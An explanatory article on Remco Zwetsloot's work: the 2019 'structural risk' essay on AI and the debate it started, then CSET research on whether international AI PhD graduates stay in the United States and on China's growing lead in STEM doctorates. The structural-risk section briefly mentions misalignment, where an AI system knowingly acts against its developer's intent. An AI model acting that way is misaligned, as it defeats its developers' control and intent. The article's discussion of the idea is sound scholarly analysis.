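# Remco Zwetsloot's research on AI talent, immigration and US-China STEM competition

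## Who is Remco Zwetsloot, and what is structural risk from AI?

Remco Zwetsloot is an international security researcher who has mainly studied where artificial intelligence (AI) specialists train and whether they stay in the United States afterwards. He did most of this work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that opened in January 2019. He later moved to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in US policy jobs. Before his studies of AI talent, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay that introduced the idea of "structural risk" from AI.

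CSET's profile of Zwetsloot lists a bachelor's degree in social science from University College Roosevelt, an M.Phil. in international relations from Oxford, an M.Phil. in political science from Yale, and earlier work at OpenAI. He was also affiliated with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe directed. The details of his doctorate are less clear, because the byline of the 2019 essay lists him as a doctoral student at Yale, while the CSET profile lists him as a doctoral scholar at the Oxford centre.

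CSET began with a grant from Open Philanthropy. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy put the grant at $55 million over five years and said it made the grant because it thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or "emergent effects" such as arms races. In *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Georgetown University promised nonpartisan analysis and named Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, as founding director. By CSET's own count, later grants brought its funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million, with Open Philanthropy still the main funder.

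Talent became an early subject because it looked like the scarce input. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019) wrote in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, CSET's September policy and research agenda, that algorithms, hardware and data are useless without skilled people. Fifty-nine percent of computer scientists with PhDs working in the United States were foreign-born. Around 80 percent of US-trained PhD graduates in AI-related fields had stayed in the country, but Zwetsloot and his colleagues feared that tighter immigration policy and foreign recruitment would reduce that share. They also found that estimates of the AI workforce ranged from 22,000 PhD-educated researchers worldwide to more than 700,000 people with machine learning skills, and that no credible figure existed for China. Where they needed firmer numbers, they used data on graduate students in computer science and computer engineering,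 a narrower group with better records.

### From student visa to green card

The usual route to residency has four stages, starting with a student visa, which covers the degree. After graduating, a foreign student can work for a limited time under Optional Practical Training (OPT). When CSET did its studies, the limit was one year for most graduates and two years longer for those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Zwetsloot and colleagues counted 172,000 international STEM students on OPT in 2016, up from 73,000 in 2014.

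The next stage is the H-1B, the main temporary work visa for skilled employees. The employer has to apply for it, and most private employers compete for a capped number each year. Universities are exempt from the cap, which makes this stage easier for PhD graduates who stay in academia. The last stage is the green card, or permanent residency. Green cards also have yearly limits, partly by country of birth, and people born in India and China can wait many years. Some graduates skip a stage, while others have to leave because their next permit does not arrive in time.

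Two measures describe whether international graduates of US universities stay in the country. The stay rate is the share who still live in the United States a given number of years after the degree, for example, five or ten. The intention-to-stay rate is the share who say, around graduation, that they plan to stay. Researchers can measure intentions years sooner, but most graduates make these plans before they have faced the H-1B and green card limits.

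### The 2019 essay

When the essay appeared on the national security site Lawfare in February 2019, most discussion of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people putting AI to unethical ends, such as making deepfakes to disrupt politics. Accidents meant systems behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. People worried about misuse wanted to restrict access and punish offenders, while those worried about accidents wanted systems that humans could interpret and that would not fail catastrophically in new circumstances.

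Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both headings tend to pick out only the last link in a causal chain. They used the First World War as an example. On one prominent reading, Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this reading is right, they contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

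Social scientists use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives in which people act, and "agency" to mean what a particular person does. The essay separates the two by asking whether harm would have been much less likely if one agent, such as a malicious user or an impatient engineer, had behaved differently. Sometimes it would have been. In many situations the chance of harm would hardly change, and the essay argues that it is then more useful to study the conditions. It compares this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, instead of what set the avalanche off.

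AI and the structure around it affect each other. The essay's main example of AI changing the structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike capability. Each side must be confident that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to hit back. Submarines, for instance, survive because an enemy cannot find them. AI might improve data collection and processing so much that some states could track submarines, missiles and command systems. A government that feared losing its arsenal would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself and the other side could not really destroy the arsenal. AI would have made any resulting war more likely, even if no AI system was used in it. The essay presents this case as an illustration and leaves open how plausible it is.

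Structure can also shape AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that, if it was over-sensitive, the car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

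This second case fits the essay's counterfactual less well than the first. If the engineers had left the brake on, the victim would probably have lived, so a change in a few people's behaviour would have made a great difference. The structural reading also assumes that other engineers under the same pressure would eventually have made the same choice, which is plausible but can't be established from one crash.

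Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can relieve such pressure with rules that bind every competitor at once, but there is no comparable authority over states. The essay quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their speed put it at a disadvantage. The essay therefore calls for social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists in AI policy, and for work on shared norms and institutions to start early. It cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals can sometimes agree. Zwetsloot's next project, the September workforce agenda, instead takes the international competition for AI talent as given and examines how the United States can keep its lead.

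### Clarifications and objections

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, Sam Clarke (2022) described structural risk as a way of looking at any risk, rather than a third category beside accidents and misuse. The post drew largely on a talk by Zwetsloot. Because any risk can be examined this way, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) is structural. One can ask how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it.

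Clarke kept two groups of cases, which match the essay's two directions. One is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The other is "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, such as nuclear war after the loss of secure second-strike forces. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse, but some cases are neither accidents nor misuse. In one, competent and well-meaning firms and states hand more and more control to AI systems because those that refuse fall behind economically or militarily.

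Clarke later wrote in a comment under the post that the abstraction now seemed mostly unnecessary or confusing. Clarke argued that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is unclear what it means to say a risk is "mostly" one of them. A reply in the thread suggested using the law's graded scale instead, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to accident.

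In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) accepted the structural category but wanted to drop the two older ones. He argued that "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He expected something in between, with people knowingly accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He classed the large majority of existential risk from AI as "structural" and compared it to climate change. He also recommended Clarke's post as a primer, although Clarke warns there against this sort of estimate.

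Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the words can suggest the opposite. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less caution. Shah's objection is serious for anyone choosing a label, but it doesn't refute the causal claim, because one can hold Boeing responsible and still ask what pressures it was under.

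A fuller classification followed in June 2024, with a revision in May 2025. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks into three groups:

- **Antecedent structural causes** come from existing norms and pressures. His example is the custom of releasing software openly, which can spread powerful models before anyone understands their dangers.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** start with the technology. He cites social media algorithms that shift what people believe, and AI that weakens nuclear deterrence.
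- **Deleterious feedback loops** are cycles that feed themselves. In his account, China's policy of merging civilian and military research deepened American distrust, and US chip restrictions then sped up China's own chip-making.

The first two groups restate the essay's two directions, and Kilian adds the third. He sees three drivers behind all of them, trust, power and incentives, which he traces from the individual to the global level. The scheme helps trace how one pressure leads to another, but it does not sort cases cleanly. Kilian calls the ordering a chicken-and-egg problem and writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which leaves the third group without a clear boundary. He also puts the use of AI to design a bioweapon under system causes, though most people would call it misuse. He proposes simulations and scenario exercises to study the interactions. Until someone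 runs these against real cases, the framework provides terms for describing structural risks more than findings about them.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind has since included structural risk in its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The lead author is the same Rohin Shah, and Dafoe is a co-author. They name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural risks. Structural risks are harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, which changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

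This definition is based on the 2019 essay's counterfactual, but it is narrower than the essay's view of structural risk. Read literally, it excludes the Uber crash, since one working brake would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues also require the cause of a structural risk to last long enough that people could in principle counteract it. Their discussion of "mistakes" includes militaries that deploy unreliable AI under competitive pressure, whereas the essay treats such pressure as a central structural concern.

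The Google DeepMind paper defines structural risks but does not address them. Its stated reason is that each one tends to need its own remedy, and often new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily supply. This is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, and it supports the essay's point that safety is partly a political problem.

Some papers still use the older two categories. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, frame the danger from AGI as a trade-off between misalignment and misuse, and discuss social factors and governance at the end. Others keep a third category under a different name. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls it "systemic" risk, which arises from complex interactions rather than from a human user or a single misbehaving system.

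The meaning of "structural" has also shifted. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe for its category of structural safety but contrasts it with "proximate" safety, meaning near-term risks from existing systems, which makes structural risks the longer-term ones. Nothing in the 2019 essay requires structural risks to be longer-term, and the Uber crash had already happened when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote it.

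In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the underlying idea inside organisations. They compare AI developers with the institutions behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and argue that an organisation can comply fully with every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. Their evidence is historical analogy, and because they chose cases that ended in disaster, it cannot show how often the same pressures end harmlessly.

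Clarke's question of whether structure is a kind of risk or a way of looking at risks remains open. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, lists "competitive dynamics" separately, alongside governance failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is closer to Clarke's view, since it treats competitive pressure as often working through other mechanisms and not as a separate starting event. Competition does not always make AI less safe, because liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can favor safety, so its effect has to be shown in each setting.

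## Do international AI PhD graduates stay in the United States?

When Zwetsloot began his work at CSET, many people in universities and Washington believed that foreign students were increasingly taking their US training home. The computer scientist Yolanda Gil, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that international PhD graduates were leaving "in larger numbers than before". Most of the worry was about China. In *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a 2018 report for a Pentagon innovation unit, Brown and Singh estimated that a quarter of STEM graduate students were Chinese and wrote that "nearly all will take their knowledge and skills back to China".

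Brown and Singh gave no data on where these graduates lived. They reasoned that the graduates would have to leave because they had no visas to stay. But that follows only if few graduates switch from student visas to another status that lets them remain.

Others relied on China's Ministry of Education, which reported that about eight students came back in 2018 for every ten who went abroad, up from one in ten in the early 2000s. In Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness*, Zwetsloot objected that these figures cover Chinese students in every country, do not separate PhDs from other degrees or AI from other subjects, and were published without an explanation of how officials collected them. The ratio is also misleading because it compares students who return in a given year with those who leave that year, who are mostly different people. While the number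 going abroad grows quickly, the returnees come from earlier, smaller classes, which keeps the ratio low. When growth slows, the ratio rises even if students are no more likely to return than before.

Chinese officials worried about losing talent. *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2020) cites a 2013 complaint by the head of the Communist Party's talent coordination group that China lost more top talent than any other country.

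### The 2019 report

Zwetsloot and his co-authors tested the belief in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, which CSET published in December 2019. They collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of US universities, which showed where the graduates worked. They also analysed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals and several existing surveys, including surveys of new PhDs by the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Computing Research Association.

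Around 90 percent of the international graduates took a job in the United States after their PhD, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. Stay rates were above 90 percent for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75 percent for Europeans. Most of those who left went to US allies and partners such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and less than 20 percent went to China. These figures imply that fewer than four in every 100 international AI PhD graduates left for China within five years.

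The belief was about a change over time, so the trend matters as much as the level. About the same share stayed to work straight after graduating in 2018 as in 2014, and neither of the two PhD surveys showed a recent fall in the wish to stay.

Graduates stayed mainly for jobs and left mainly because of immigration difficulties and cultural factors. Immigration rules also seem to have affected where those who stayed worked. Among graduates who went into the private sector, more than 40 percent of Americans worked at small companies, compared with less than 20 percent of international graduates. CSET attributed much of this difference to the cost and slowness of visa sponsorship, which are harder for start-ups to manage than for large firms.

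The career data cover only the first five years after the degree. The report compares the classes of 2014 to 2018 and came out in 2019, so the five-year rate must be based on the oldest graduates in the sample. A steady first-year rate can't show that the later classes would also stay five years. Zwetsloot acknowledged this in the Good Authority article, noting that recent graduates might still take a first job in the United States but have changed their minds about remaining for good.

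A larger limitation is that the report could track only PhD graduates, who made up just 5 percent of international AI graduates of US universities. No survey followed the master's graduates, who made up 79 percent, or the bachelor's graduates, who made up 16 percent. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, has since estimated that across all subjects, about three-quarters of international PhD graduates stay long term, along with half of master's graduates and fewer than one in five bachelor's graduates. If AI graduates stayed at those rates, a little under half of all international AI graduates would remain. The true share may be higher because AI pays well, but the 80 to 90 percent in the CSET report describes a small group that is unusually likely to stay.

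### What graduates plan, and why some leave

*Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) covers all STEM fields, not just AI. It uses the NSF's Survey of Earned Doctorates, a yearly census of about 55,000 new PhDs with a response rate above 90 percent. The survey asks graduates where they intend to live in the year after graduation. In 2017, 87 percent of international graduates in computer science intended to live in the United States, as did 85 percent in engineering, 79 percent in mathematics and 69 percent in agriculture. Between 2000 and 2017, the rates held steady or rose slightly in all seven fields.

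Chinese graduates were an exception to the upward trend. The average share planning to stay fell from 95 percent in 2000–2005 to 91 percent in 2006–2011 and 87 percent in 2012–2017. In the year-by-year data, most of this decline came before 2010, and rates then stayed roughly level. In computer science, the Chinese rate reached nearly 95 percent in 2016–2017, although early data for 2018, from about half the eventual respondents, put it four points lower, at 90 percent. People who warned of a Chinese "reverse brain drain" were right that plans had changed since 2000, but the change was modest and had largely stopped by the time they did so.

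The survey measures plans for a single year. Zwetsloot and colleagues defended it by pointing out that the nationalities with the highest intention-to-stay rates also have the highest actual stay rates. That makes the survey useful for comparing nationalities, but it doesn't measure how many people carry out their plans.

CSET surveyed 254 recent PhD graduates of 20 top-ranking US AI programmes to learn about their motives. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot reported the answers about work in *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020) and those about visas and location in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020). Respondents working abroad said they were likely to move to another country. Those who were not citizens of the country where they worked were also more likely than noncitizens in the United States to have temporary status and no plan to apply for permanent status. Departures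 may therefore not be final, though a survey of 254 people can include only a small number who left. Zwetsloot (2021) reported that about 60 percent of AI PhDs who had left the United States said immigration issues were relevant to their decision.

### Ten and fifteen years after the degree

*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) followed the 2020 brief's suggestion to use a different NSF survey, the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, to measure where graduates actually live. According to CSET, roughly 77 percent of the more than 178,000 international graduates who earned STEM PhDs between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in February 2017. The rate was 90 percent for Chinese graduates, 87 percent for Indians and 66 percent for everyone else. In computer science and mathematics, it was 76 percent, nearly the same as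 for STEM as a whole.

In a survey of many graduating classes on a single date, the stay rate was 81 percent for the 2012–2015 classes and 73 percent for the 2000–2003 classes. Graduates may leave gradually over time, or the older classes may have been more inclined to leave from the start, and one survey can't show which. Economic conditions also matter, since more graduates left after the dot-com crash and around the recession of the late 2000s.

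Of about 80,000 international graduates from 2000 to 2007, 70 percent had become permanent residents or citizens. Indian graduates took longer to get permanent residency because of the per-country limits on green cards. But everyone in the Indian backlog at the time of the study had applied in 2010 or later, so the backlog's effect on whether people stay had barely begun to appear in the data.

Corrigan and colleagues first used the newer 2019 wave of the survey, which also gave a stay rate of about 77 percent. They switched to the 2017 wave after the NSF warned that graduates living abroad had been less likely to respond, which would make the estimated stay rate too high.

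*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks graduates through their publications instead of surveys. It uses machine learning to match STEM dissertations that US universities accepted between 1980 and 2019 with their authors' later scientific papers, and takes each author's location from the institution named on the paper. The main results cover graduates with at least five matched publications. About 10 percent of them were publishing from another country five years after the degree, 20 percent after ten years and 25 percent after fifteen. These rates have been stable for decades.

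These percentages look lower than CSET's leave rates, but they have a different denominator, because they count American graduates as well as foreign ones. To convert them, divide the share of all graduates who left by the share who are foreign:

foreign stay rate = 1 − (leavers as a share of all graduates ÷ foreign share of all graduates)

The formula assumes that everyone who leaves is foreign. Shvadron and colleagues put the ratio in brackets at about 25 percent after five years and 50 percent after fifteen, so about 75 percent of foreign graduates would remain after five years and 50 percent after fifteen.

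The stay rates of 75 and 50 percent are lower bounds because some leavers are Americans who moved abroad, and excluding them would raise the foreign stay rate. The bounds are rough because the foreign share covers all graduates, while the leavers come only from those who keep publishing. If graduates who publish are less international than the rest, the true rate could fall below the bound. Rounding also affects the estimates. Dividing the headline 25 percent who left by a foreign share of 40 to 45 percent implies a fifteen-year stay rate closer to 40 percent than 50.

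The two approaches give similar stay rates after five years, at least 75 percent in one and more than 80 percent of AI PhDs in the other. The gap between 50 percent and the 2022 brief's 77 percent is larger, partly because the brief's figure includes people who had graduated less than two years earlier. The brief's 2000–2003 classes are a fairer comparison, and they had a stay rate of 73 percent about 13 to 17 years after the degree.

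Emigration by American graduates can't easily explain the remaining 23 points. If both figures were right for the same population, roughly one in six American graduates would be working abroad after fifteen years, yet about 96 percent plan to stay in the country when they finish. The difference in whom each study counts probably matters more. Shvadron and colleagues follow active scientists, who compete for academic jobs internationally, and miss people who join a company and stop publishing. About 60 percent of the AI PhDs in the 2019 report went to companies. The survey has the opposite weakness because it reaches too few people abroad. The true long-term rate for all STEM graduates is plausibly between the two figures.

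Shvadron and colleagues found that between 20 and 30 percent of graduates with AI-related dissertations left the United States within fifteen years. They do not give the foreign share of these graduates. If that share is close to the 60 percent that is usual in computer science, the same conversion gives a foreign stay rate between a half and two-thirds. The 2019 report's forecast that stay rates would remain high beyond five years is its weakest claim about retention, at least for graduates who remain in research.

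The CSET report's finding about destinations has held up better. Among the 2015–2019 graduates who left within five years, about half went to Asia, and 40 percent of those who moved to East and South Asia went to China. Roughly a fifth of those who left therefore went to China, close to the figure in the report, although China has been the most common Asian destination since the mid-2000s.

Patent citations also suggest that the United States loses less than one might expect when these scientists leave. American patent holders account for about 70 percent of worldwide patent citations to the papers the scientists wrote before leaving, and 50 percent of citations to their later papers. The destination country's share rises from 2 to 10 percent. Patent citations miss much of what a researcher brings to a laboratory, such as a sense of which problems are worth trying, so the loss could be greater.

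### Have stay rates fallen since?

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the NSF office that runs both PhD surveys, has published newer figures. NCSES (2025) found that 73 percent of those who earned science and engineering PhDs on temporary visas between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the United States in 2023. These people were four to six years past the degree. The 2022 brief has graduates at about the same stage, which allows a comparison:

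| PhD classes | Year of survey | All international | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 (Corrigan and colleagues) | 2017 | 75% | 85% | 86% |
| 2012–2013 (Corrigan and colleagues) | 2017 | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| 2017–2019 (NCSES) | 2023 | 73% | 83% | 86% |

The newer rates are a little lower overall and for China, but the two sources define fields and foreign graduates slightly differently, so a difference of two or three points may not reflect a real change. The rates would have fallen much further if recent Chinese graduates had left en masse. Across all subjects, the share of new PhDs on temporary visas who intended to stay rose from 72.0 percent in 2018 to 75.8 percent in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. Both series end before 2025, so they can't show any effect of the second Trump administration.

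In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) returned to a sample of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had done their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

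With only 100 people in the sample, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent because of sampling error alone. Everyone in the sample had also already published at a top conference while based in the US, and such people can get jobs and visas more easily than most. The ten who returned were unusually influential, which a retention rate doesn't measure. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

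Some counts of departures look far more alarming. ICAS's *Coming Home* cites a study in which the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with the share going to China up from 48 to 67 percent. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that returns to China from all countries rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The two series must cover different groups of scientists, since the first implies more than 1,700 moves to China from the United States alone in 2021. Neither is a rate, and the number of Chinese scientists who could leave has also grown, though probably not enough to explain a near tripling of US departures in eleven years. These counts include established scientists as well as new graduates, so departures could rise among mid-career professors while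 the stay rates of recent PhDs hardly change.

The Hoover Institution (2026) studied 356 authors of papers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and found that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned home. This can't show what share of US-trained researchers go back, because the sample started with people who write papers for a Chinese company, most of whom will live in China. The more informative finding is that over half of the authors had never worked or studied at an institution outside China.

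### Retaining people and attracting them

A stay rate covers only people who came, so it can remain the same even if fewer come. If 1,000 Chinese students start AI PhDs in the United States and 90 percent stay, the country gains 900 researchers, but if 600 start, the same rate adds only 540. The rate might even rise, because the students most put off by visa trouble or suspicion would never have applied.

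The conference data suggest that this has begun to happen in AI. The Economist applied the method behind the 2019 sample to the December 2025 NeurIPS meeting, using 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers. Half of the researchers had started their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Of those with a first degree from China, about a third worked there in 2019, 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025. About 37 percent of all the researchers worked for Chinese organisations, up from 11 percent in 2019, and 32 percent worked for American ones, down from 59 percent.

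Some of this shift may come from who chooses to publish. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in companies that keep their results secret. This seems unlikely to explain a doubling of the share who remain in China.

One figure in the same data points to weaker retention. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent were back in China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. This is consistent with the Carnegie count, because the 28 percent includes people who trained in Europe and elsewhere, and each conference brings new authors, many of them young. Sheehan and Zhuang followed only people already in the United States in 2019. But the increase could also reflect a change among younger researchers that the Carnegie sample is too old to capture.

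The Association of American Universities cites official figures showing that international enrolment in science and engineering in the United States fell 9 percent between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, and that enrolment in master's programmes fell 24 percent. The drop among new students was probably steeper than 9 percent, because total enrolment includes students who arrived in earlier years. Master's students made up nearly four-fifths of international AI graduates when Zwetsloot counted them. The effect on PhD graduates will take longer to appear. Students who start a PhD in 2025 will typically graduate around 2030, so their five-year stay rate can't be measured until about 2035.

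## How many more STEM PhDs does China produce than the United States?

Chinese universities now award roughly twice as many STEM PhDs a year as American ones, though the ratio depends on which fields count as STEM. Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues compared the two countries in a CSET brief, *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (August 2021). In 2000, US universities awarded 18,289 STEM doctorates and Chinese universities 9,038. By 2007 China was ahead, with 30,340 to 23,181, and in 2019 it awarded about 1.5 times as many as the United States, 49,498 to 33,759. The Chinese figures for 2004 to 2006 are missing, so China may have overtaken the United States a year or two before 2007.

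Zwetsloot and colleagues attribute China's growth to state investment. Between 2003 and 2007, the government approved more than 1,300 new PhD programmes, and the number of STEM PhDs awarded each year more than doubled. The new programmes can explain only part of that increase, because nearly half were approved in 2006 and most Chinese doctoral students take three to five years to graduate. Growth then slowed while the government focused on quality. It picked up again as the education ministry roughly doubled its spending on higher education between 2012 and 2021. The number of students starting STEM PhDs rose from 59,670 in 2016 to 83,134 in 2019.

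### The projection for 2025

Those new students are the basis of the brief's forecast. China publishes the number of people who start a PhD each year, and in 2015–2019 there were on average 93 STEM graduates for every 100 students who had started six years earlier. Zwetsloot and colleagues applied this ratio to the entrants of 2019:

Chinese graduates in 2025 = 83,134 × 0.93 ≈ 77,300

With the unrounded ratio, the result is the published figure of 77,179.

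The US government publishes no equivalent count of entrants, so the American forecast uses growth rates instead. In a survey of graduate departments by the Council of Graduate Schools, the number of new STEM PhD students grew by an average of 2.85 percent a year before 2020. The brief assumes that the number of graduates would grow at the same pace six years later:

US graduates in 2025 = 33,759 × 1.0285⁶ ≈ 39,959

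The Chinese forecast assumes that the ratio stays the same. Zwetsloot and colleagues warned that fast growth could harm teaching and lead more students to drop out, which would make 77,179 too high. They also noted that it could be too low, because most students finish in less than six years. While enrolment is rising, each graduating class then comes from a later and larger group of entrants than the formula uses. The American forecast assumes that completion rates and the length of a PhD stay the same. Neither forecast accounts for the pandemic, because the data for both end in 2019.

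### Which fields count as STEM

The main comparison includes health sciences, the hardest fields to match between the two countries. American figures separate research degrees in medical sciences from professional degrees such as the MD, and the brief excludes the professional degrees. China reports a single total for "medicine", which covers epidemiology and pharmacology but also clinical training and Chinese medicine. Zwetsloot and colleagues included that total because they expected many of these graduates to have substantial research experience. The National Science Board, which oversees the NSF's official statistics, left China's medicine total out of *Considerations for International Comparisons of S&E Doctoral Degrees* (2023).

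| Fields counted | US, 2019 | China, 2019 | US, 2025 (projected) | China, 2025 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM with health sciences | 33,759 | 49,498 | 39,959 | 77,179 |
| STEM without health sciences | 30,609 | 39,830 | 35,622 | 59,053 |
| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 43,398 | 41,890 | 49,538 | 61,326 |
| All fields | 73,052 | 62,578 | – | – |

Excluding health sciences shrinks China's lead in 2019 from 47 to 30 percent. Including social sciences puts the United States slightly ahead, as it is across all fields, because far more American doctoral students choose subjects outside STEM.

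The United States leads narrowly in the science and engineering row because medicine is counted differently for each country. The row follows the National Science Board's method, which includes 3,150 American doctorates in medical sciences but excludes all 9,668 Chinese doctorates in medicine. China leads by 41,890 to 40,248 if both countries' health degrees are excluded, and by more than 8,000 if both are included. China also classifies political science and sociology as "law", so the row excludes some of its social scientists. The United States was probably not ahead in 2019 on any consistent definition weighted mostly toward science and engineering.

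### The forecast against later counts

The forecast can be checked against official figures for 2022 under two of these definitions. The figures without health sciences come from *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth*, by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Its Chinese series matches the brief's almost exactly in 2000 and 2007, while its American series is a little broader. The figures for science and engineering with social sciences come from the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026).

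| Definition | Country | Forecast for 2022 | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM without health sciences (ITIF) | China | 43,140 | 50,970 | +18% |
| STEM without health sciences (ITIF) | US | 33,020 | 33,820 | +2% |
| Science and engineering (National Science Board) | China | 45,153 | 53,400 | +18% |
| Science and engineering (National Science Board) | US | 46,367 | 44,700 | −4% |

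The brief's projections were about right for the United States and much too low for China. It projected that the United States would keep its lead in science and engineering through 2022, but China was already almost 9,000 PhDs ahead that year. The National Science Board now says China overtook the United States in 2019. That date is earlier partly because the Board takes its US figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which counts somewhat differently from the US education statistics in the brief.

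The six-year gap probably explains most of the error. In 2015–2019, the number of STEM graduates averaged 85 percent of the number who had started four years earlier. Applying that ratio to the 74,883 entrants of 2018 gives about 63,700 graduates in 2022, including health sciences, which is 15 percent more than the brief had forecast. Pandemic delays may also have pushed some students from earlier years into the class of 2022, but the totals have kept rising since.

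For later years, China's annual education communiqués give only totals for all fields. Chinese universities awarded 97,200 doctorates in 2024, according to *2024 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2025), and 112,900 in 2025, according to *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026). If 79 percent were in STEM, as in 2019, China produced about 77,000 STEM PhDs in 2024 and 89,000 in 2025. The brief had forecast 69,519 for 2024 and 77,179 for 2025. The 2025 forecast would be correct only if the STEM share had fallen to 68 percent, which is below the lowest share in the brief's data, 71 percent in 2010.

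American output has hardly grown in the same period. NCSES counted 57,806 research doctorates in all fields in 2023 and 58,131 in 2024. Doctoral enrolment has grown faster, rising 10.2 percent in science, engineering and health between 2020 and 2024, according to NCSES's *Enrollment of master's students and doctoral students in science, engineering, and health*. That is about 2.5 percent a year, close to the growth the brief assumed, but enrolment also rises when students take longer to finish. If the forecast of 40,000 American STEM PhDs in 2025 was roughly right, the ratio that year was about 2.2 to 1, not the 1.9 to 1 Zwetsloot and colleagues expected. China has about four times as many people, so the United States still trains nearly twice as many STEM PhDs per head.

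### China's plans for doctoral education

In Axios' *China's STEM Ph.D. push*, published when the brief came out, Zwetsloot said he saw no reason to expect a slowdown after 2025 if China kept investing at the same scale. There has been no slowdown so far. Chinese universities admitted 171,100 doctoral students in 2024 and 201,600 in 2025, almost 80 percent more than graduated that year. If the four-year ratio of 85 percent held for all subjects, China would award about 170,000 doctorates in 2029.

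The ratio may change because the government is both expanding and reforming doctoral education. In October 2024 the Communist Party and the State Council issued joint guidelines on doctoral education, summarised in Qilu Evening News' *提升博士专业学位授权点占比* (2024). They call for more programmes in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, and for training more of the country's top specialists at home to make China self-reliant in technology. They also call for a larger share of professional doctorates and for universities to move more students out of PhD programmes early. More early exits would lower the completion rate, and a shift to professional degrees would make the total a poorer measure of how many researchers China trains.

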